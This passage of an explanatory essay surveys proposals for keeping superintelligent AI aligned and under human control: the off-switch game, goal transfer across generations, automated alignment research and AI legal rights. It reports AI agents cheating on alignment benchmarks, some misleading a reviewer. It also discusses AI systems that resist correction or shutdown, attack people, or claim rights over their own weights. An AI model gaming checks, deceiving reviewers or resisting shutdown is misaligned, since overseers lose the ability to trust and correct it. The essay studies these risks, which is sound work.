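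Some people building these systems share part of Yampolskiy's view. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November, according to VOA, that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Altman and Brockman warn that even a fully aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If Yampolskiy is right, a waiting period would only postpone the loss of control, and people could keep control only by never building superintelligence.

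## Proposals to align successors with human values

If people fail to prevent superintelligence, or decide to build it after a delay, their future will depend on its goals. Alignment then requires giving good goals to the first AI system that can design its own successor, and ensuring that every later system keeps them, including systems that no person designed or understands.

Alignment preserves human control only if the successors' goals include it, since even a benevolent successor could leave people without control. Good goals alone therefore do not refute premise 4. Proposals differ in how far they make human control one of those goals.

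### What to align an AI system with

Suppose a retired teacher tells an AI system to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. An obedient system transfers the money. A system that tries to satisfy her preferences notices that she has always avoided risk and asks whether she is sure. A system that acts on what she would want if she were better informed reads the accounts, sees that the restaurant is about to fail, and leaves her money where it is.

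Obedience keeps the teacher in charge and is easy to check, because anyone can compare her order with what happened. But an obedient system is only as good as the person giving the orders, and it would serve a dictator just as well. Harris also quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that intelligence and subservience are not fully compatible in a slave, because more intelligent slaves insist more on their own way of doing things. Wiener was reasoning from people, and a machine might lack their pride. Still, anyone who gives a brief order to a far more capable system leaves most of the decisions to it, and detailed orders would waste its ability.

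Stuart Russell instead proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) stresses that much of this uncertainty is unavoidable because human goals are neither clear nor stable.

However, the same behaviour can be consistent with different preferences. A man who buys cigarettes every day and tries to quit every January might prefer smoking and be trying to please his wife, or he might prefer to quit but be addicted. Both explanations fit his behaviour. To choose between them, the machine needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations does not provide this assumption.

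Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, departs furthest from what people say and do. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where these idealised wishes agreed. The proposal is attractive because it would not make today's mistakes permanent. A superintelligence that served the preferences of slaveholders in 1800 might have preserved slavery, whereas one that acted on what they would have wanted if they had understood the people they enslaved might have ended it.

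But nobody could check the answer. If the system concluded that wiser people would want to abolish elections, people today could not tell whether this was a correct extrapolation or a disastrous error. The idealised wishes might also agree on little, or depend on the order in which the imaginary people learned things. Yudkowsky later wrote that the idea was too complicated for the first advanced AI. It also gives living people little say, because the system would act on its prediction of what they would want if they were wiser rather than on what they want now.

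### Whose values count

All three approaches become harder when an AI system has to serve more than one person. Suppose that three equally large groups rank ways to spend the wealth that AI creates. The first group ranks hospitals first, then schools, then parks. The second ranks schools first, then parks, then hospitals, and the third ranks parks first, then hospitals, then schools. Two thirds of the people then prefer hospitals to schools, two thirds prefer schools to parks, and two thirds prefer parks to hospitals. An AI system that tried to do what the majority wanted could not settle on any option, because a majority would always prefer another.

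The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining individual rankings into a common one must violate at least one of a few conditions that most people find reasonable. Counting how strongly people feel, as well as how they rank the options, avoids this problem, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's desires, and people gain by exaggerating. Someone must also decide whose values to include. Children, future generations and animals cannot speak for themselves, and some AI systems might one day have interests that count.

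For now, developers decide which values their AI models should follow. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for AI behavior, then trained a model on the result. This gave members of the public some influence, but Anthropic chose the method and most people had no part in it.

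A more modest aim is for an AI system to help people while preserving their ability to argue, vote and change its instructions, so that nobody has to find the right values in advance. This only works if the system lets people correct it, but a system that pursues a fixed goal has reason to resist correction.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot moves first and can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether the action would benefit her.

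Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which is true. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure whether an action would help or hurt a human does best by waiting for her decision, because she will stop the action exactly when it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whatever the robot's exact beliefs, as long as it has this uncertainty and the human chooses rationally. Earlier researchers had adjusted a machine's goals to make it, at best, indifferent to being switched off, whereas the robot in this model prefers to keep the switch.

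The robot's preference for waiting weakens as it becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, and at complete certainty they are equal. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 10e less, so in this example the robot waits only if e is smaller than its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
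|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A machine should sometimes ignore a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might reasonably think that it made fewer mistakes than any adult, and so see the same reason to ignore everyone.

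Designers could make the robot less certain, but a robot that is far too uncertain is useless because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance the robot's uncertainty against the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a version in which the human can send the robot a message. She has no incentive to lie, but she can still make honest mistakes.

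The original model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that once an AI system has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. People then lose control, but still get good results if the system has learned correctly. If it started from a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes, as in the case of the smoker, it will be confidently wrong and nobody will be able to stop it.

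The theorem also assumes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human. It gives engineers a reason to build systems with that goal and some uncertainty about what it involves, but it doesn't show how to train a neural network to have either.

### Passing goals from one generation to the next

A first system with the right goals would still have to pass them on to its successors, because each new network acquires its goals during its own training.

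If each handover independently preserves the goals with probability p, they survive n handovers with probability pⁿ. Over 20 handovers, that probability is about 0.82 if p = 0.99. It is only about 0.36 if p = 0.95, so a method that works 19 times out of 20 would probably fail at least once.

Checks between generations can greatly reduce the failure rate. If testers examined each new system before it took over, caught 80 per cent of failures, and had developers fix them, only 1 per cent of handovers would go wrong instead of 5 per cent at p = 0.95.

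| Chance that one handover preserves the goals | Survive 20 handovers without checks | Survive 20 handovers with checks that catch 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 67% |

People might also repair a failure after it happens. If 5 per cent of handovers spoil good goals, and people restore them in half of the generations that start with bad ones, then about 91 per cent of generations have good goals in the long run (0.5 / 0.55). But this assumes that a system with bad goals cannot prevent the repair. If even one such system takes control, the corrections end, so the ability to switch a system off matters more than the accuracy of any single handover.

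Real handovers would depend on one another. If the same method produced every generation, a success would suggest that the method was sound, and the goals might survive much longer than the formula implies. But later systems would be more capable and harder to test, so each handover might be less likely to succeed, and testers might catch a smaller share of the failures. A predecessor would also have reason to preserve its goals, good or bad.

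Errors can also pass unintentionally from one model to another. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines what happens when a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, using four training procedures and two datasets of human preferences. The stronger model can become confidently wrong on the examples that the weaker one misjudges. The study suggests that variance in the stronger model's outputs could serve as an early warning. It covers only single handovers, so it does not measure how errors would build up over twenty handovers.

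### Letting AI do the alignment research

More frequent handovers would require more alignment research than people can do, so Anthropic has been testing whether AI can do some of it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of how a weak model can best train a strong one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI system that surpasses them. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong one would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong one to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

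Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and moderately on programming (0.47). But another of their leading methods brought no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system.

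The agents also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one that found the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer without consulting the weak one. The researchers could detect and disqualify such entries because they knew the correct answers, but people supervising a real superintelligence often would not know them.

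In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception, seeking power, and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's other abilities. One additional benchmark for each kind of behaviour was hidden from the agents.

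Each result is the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 40 to 91 per cent of cases would close 85 per cent of the gap. The agents averaged 85 per cent for deception, while methods proposed by six human researchers averaged 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. Across the ten kinds of behaviour, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Their methods also improved scores on all ten hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

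The agents beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of behaviour for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is more surprising.

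In the test that most resembles aligning a successor, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received the company's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve on. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment gives little idea of what would happen if they differed greatly.

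A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

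### Whether AI can be trusted to align its successors

These experiments used problems that a benchmark can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the decisive problems cannot be scored this way. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next and to judge whether it is safe to use. They argue that the plan could fail even if no system secretly has other goals and sabotages the work.

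Someone eventually has to decide whether the combined evidence shows that the next system is safe. No benchmark can score that decision, and human judgement about it may be wrong in consistent ways. If developers train AI systems to do research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people do not notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system.

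Many studies may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose ten studies indicate that the next system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, that probability rises to 10 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in research done by AI than in research done by humans, because copies of one model share the same weights and training.

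Defenders of the plan can reply that human researchers also share assumptions and overlook mistakes, and that a world in which AI rapidly improves AI might leave people no time to do the work without AI's help. Researchers can also use AI to improve human judgement. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person judges only the step on which they disagree. Anthropic suggests that better ways for weak models to train strong ones could produce AI systems that are good at research problems that are hard to score. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but unproven. Debate, for example, works best for arguments in which each step follows from the last, and less well for judgements that combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

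So far, there is good evidence that AI can find and test fixes for faults that people know how to measure, but almost none that it can judge whether a more capable system is safe overall. A cautious developer would use AI to find and test fixes but keep people responsible for judging overall safety. That would slow the handovers, since people would have to understand the evidence before each one. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the most serious failures may appear only when a system works for days, and so take far longer to study. This is a reason to combine automated research with limits on the speed of self-improvement.

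### Care without obedience

Geoffrey Hinton suggests that people should stop trying to stay in command of machines that are much cleverer than they are. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it values people as a mother values her child. He reasons that a mother and her baby, who influences her by crying, are the one familiar case of a less capable being strongly influencing a more capable one.

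The proposal avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game. A mother does not stop caring about her child when she discovers that she makes better decisions than the child, so an AI's care for people would not disappear as the AI became more certain. That care might also last through many generations, because an AI that cared about people would want its successors to care about them too.

But nobody knows how to produce such care in a neural network, or how to tell it from a good imitation. Mothers also favour their own children, so an AI with maternal instincts might put its user ahead of everyone else. Hinton's comparison leaves out that children grow up and take over, whereas people looked after by ever more capable machines would stay dependent, with no more control than people under the guardian that nobody can dismiss. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has objected on similar grounds,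 arguing that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

The political scientist Rafizadeh, who discusses Hinton's proposal in Arab News, hopes engineers may not need to add the care. In his experience the most intelligent people are often the kindest, and he suggests that a superintelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are inefficient, though he admits that nobody knows whether it would. Even if his observation holds for people, domination is inefficient only for those who need the cooperation of those they dominate.

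### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Another group of proposals would make peace worthwhile for AI systems whose goals are not good. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI with human-level abilities and its own long-term plans will by default want things that people do not, which puts the two sides in competition. Because the law treats an AI system as property that its owner may delete at any time, the system has little to lose by fighting, and people who know this have a reason to strike first.

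Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. People and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would lose those benefits if it started a war. The argument rests on human safety rather than AI welfare, and companies already have these rights even though nobody thinks they have feelings.

Suppose an AI system could gain 60 by attacking, and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If it has no rights and earns nothing, it gains by attacking. If peaceful trade brings it 10 a year, the trade is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so it does better by keeping the peace. But if people have less to offer and the trade brings only 2 a year, the trade is worth 20, and the system does better by attacking.

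Economists would point out that trade can benefit a party that is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still gains by hiring one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. An AI system might likewise leave some work to people. However, this shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking their land and energy. Most owners no longer found it worthwhile to feed horses after lorries arrived, even though horses could still pull carts.

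Peace also depends on trust. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game with two stable outcomes, in which either both sides keep the peace or both attack. Even if both would be better off with peace, each will attack if it expects the other to. Rights could help by giving an AI system reason to expect fair treatment, if it believed courts would enforce them.

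Giving AI systems rights could itself be dangerous. Bengio has warned that people might then no longer be allowed to shut them down. This objection applies strongly to *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give each AI system an inalienable right to own its weights and the computers it needs. People could then not retrain a faulty system without its consent, and would lose the corrections between generations that keep small errors from building up. *Against Coercion* argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal because the agreement would also protect AI systems from each other. But powerful AI systems could protect each other without including people in the agreement.

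More limited rights might still let people shut AI systems down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights and human safety are compatible if the law balances them and follows a fair procedure. People, for example, have a right to liberty, but the police can arrest them and a court can imprison them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI system, unlike a person, may suffer no lasting harm from a temporary shutdown. Officials could therefore suspend a dangerous system immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. A system that expected to lose the hearing would still have a reason to resist, but a weaker one than if its owner could delete it without a hearing.

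Whether to grant AI systems rights is also a moral decision if some of them may be conscious. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that denying such systems full rights could mean treating persons as disposable property on a large scale, while granting those rights could mean sacrificing human interests for machines that feel nothing. If the systems had full rights, even an ordinary safety test might count as a violation. The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't resolve this dilemma, since a company can own property without being a person in the moral sense.

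Peace would also not be enough to keep people in control. AI systems that could own property could save, invest and buy land. If they worked faster and more cheaply than people, they might legally come to own most of the economy, a form of gradual disempowerment that courts would protect. Governments could tax AI wealth, limit how much AI systems may own, and bar them from voting and paying for political campaigns. They would need to act early, because AI systems that already owned most of the economy would have a reason to oppose such laws and the money to do so.
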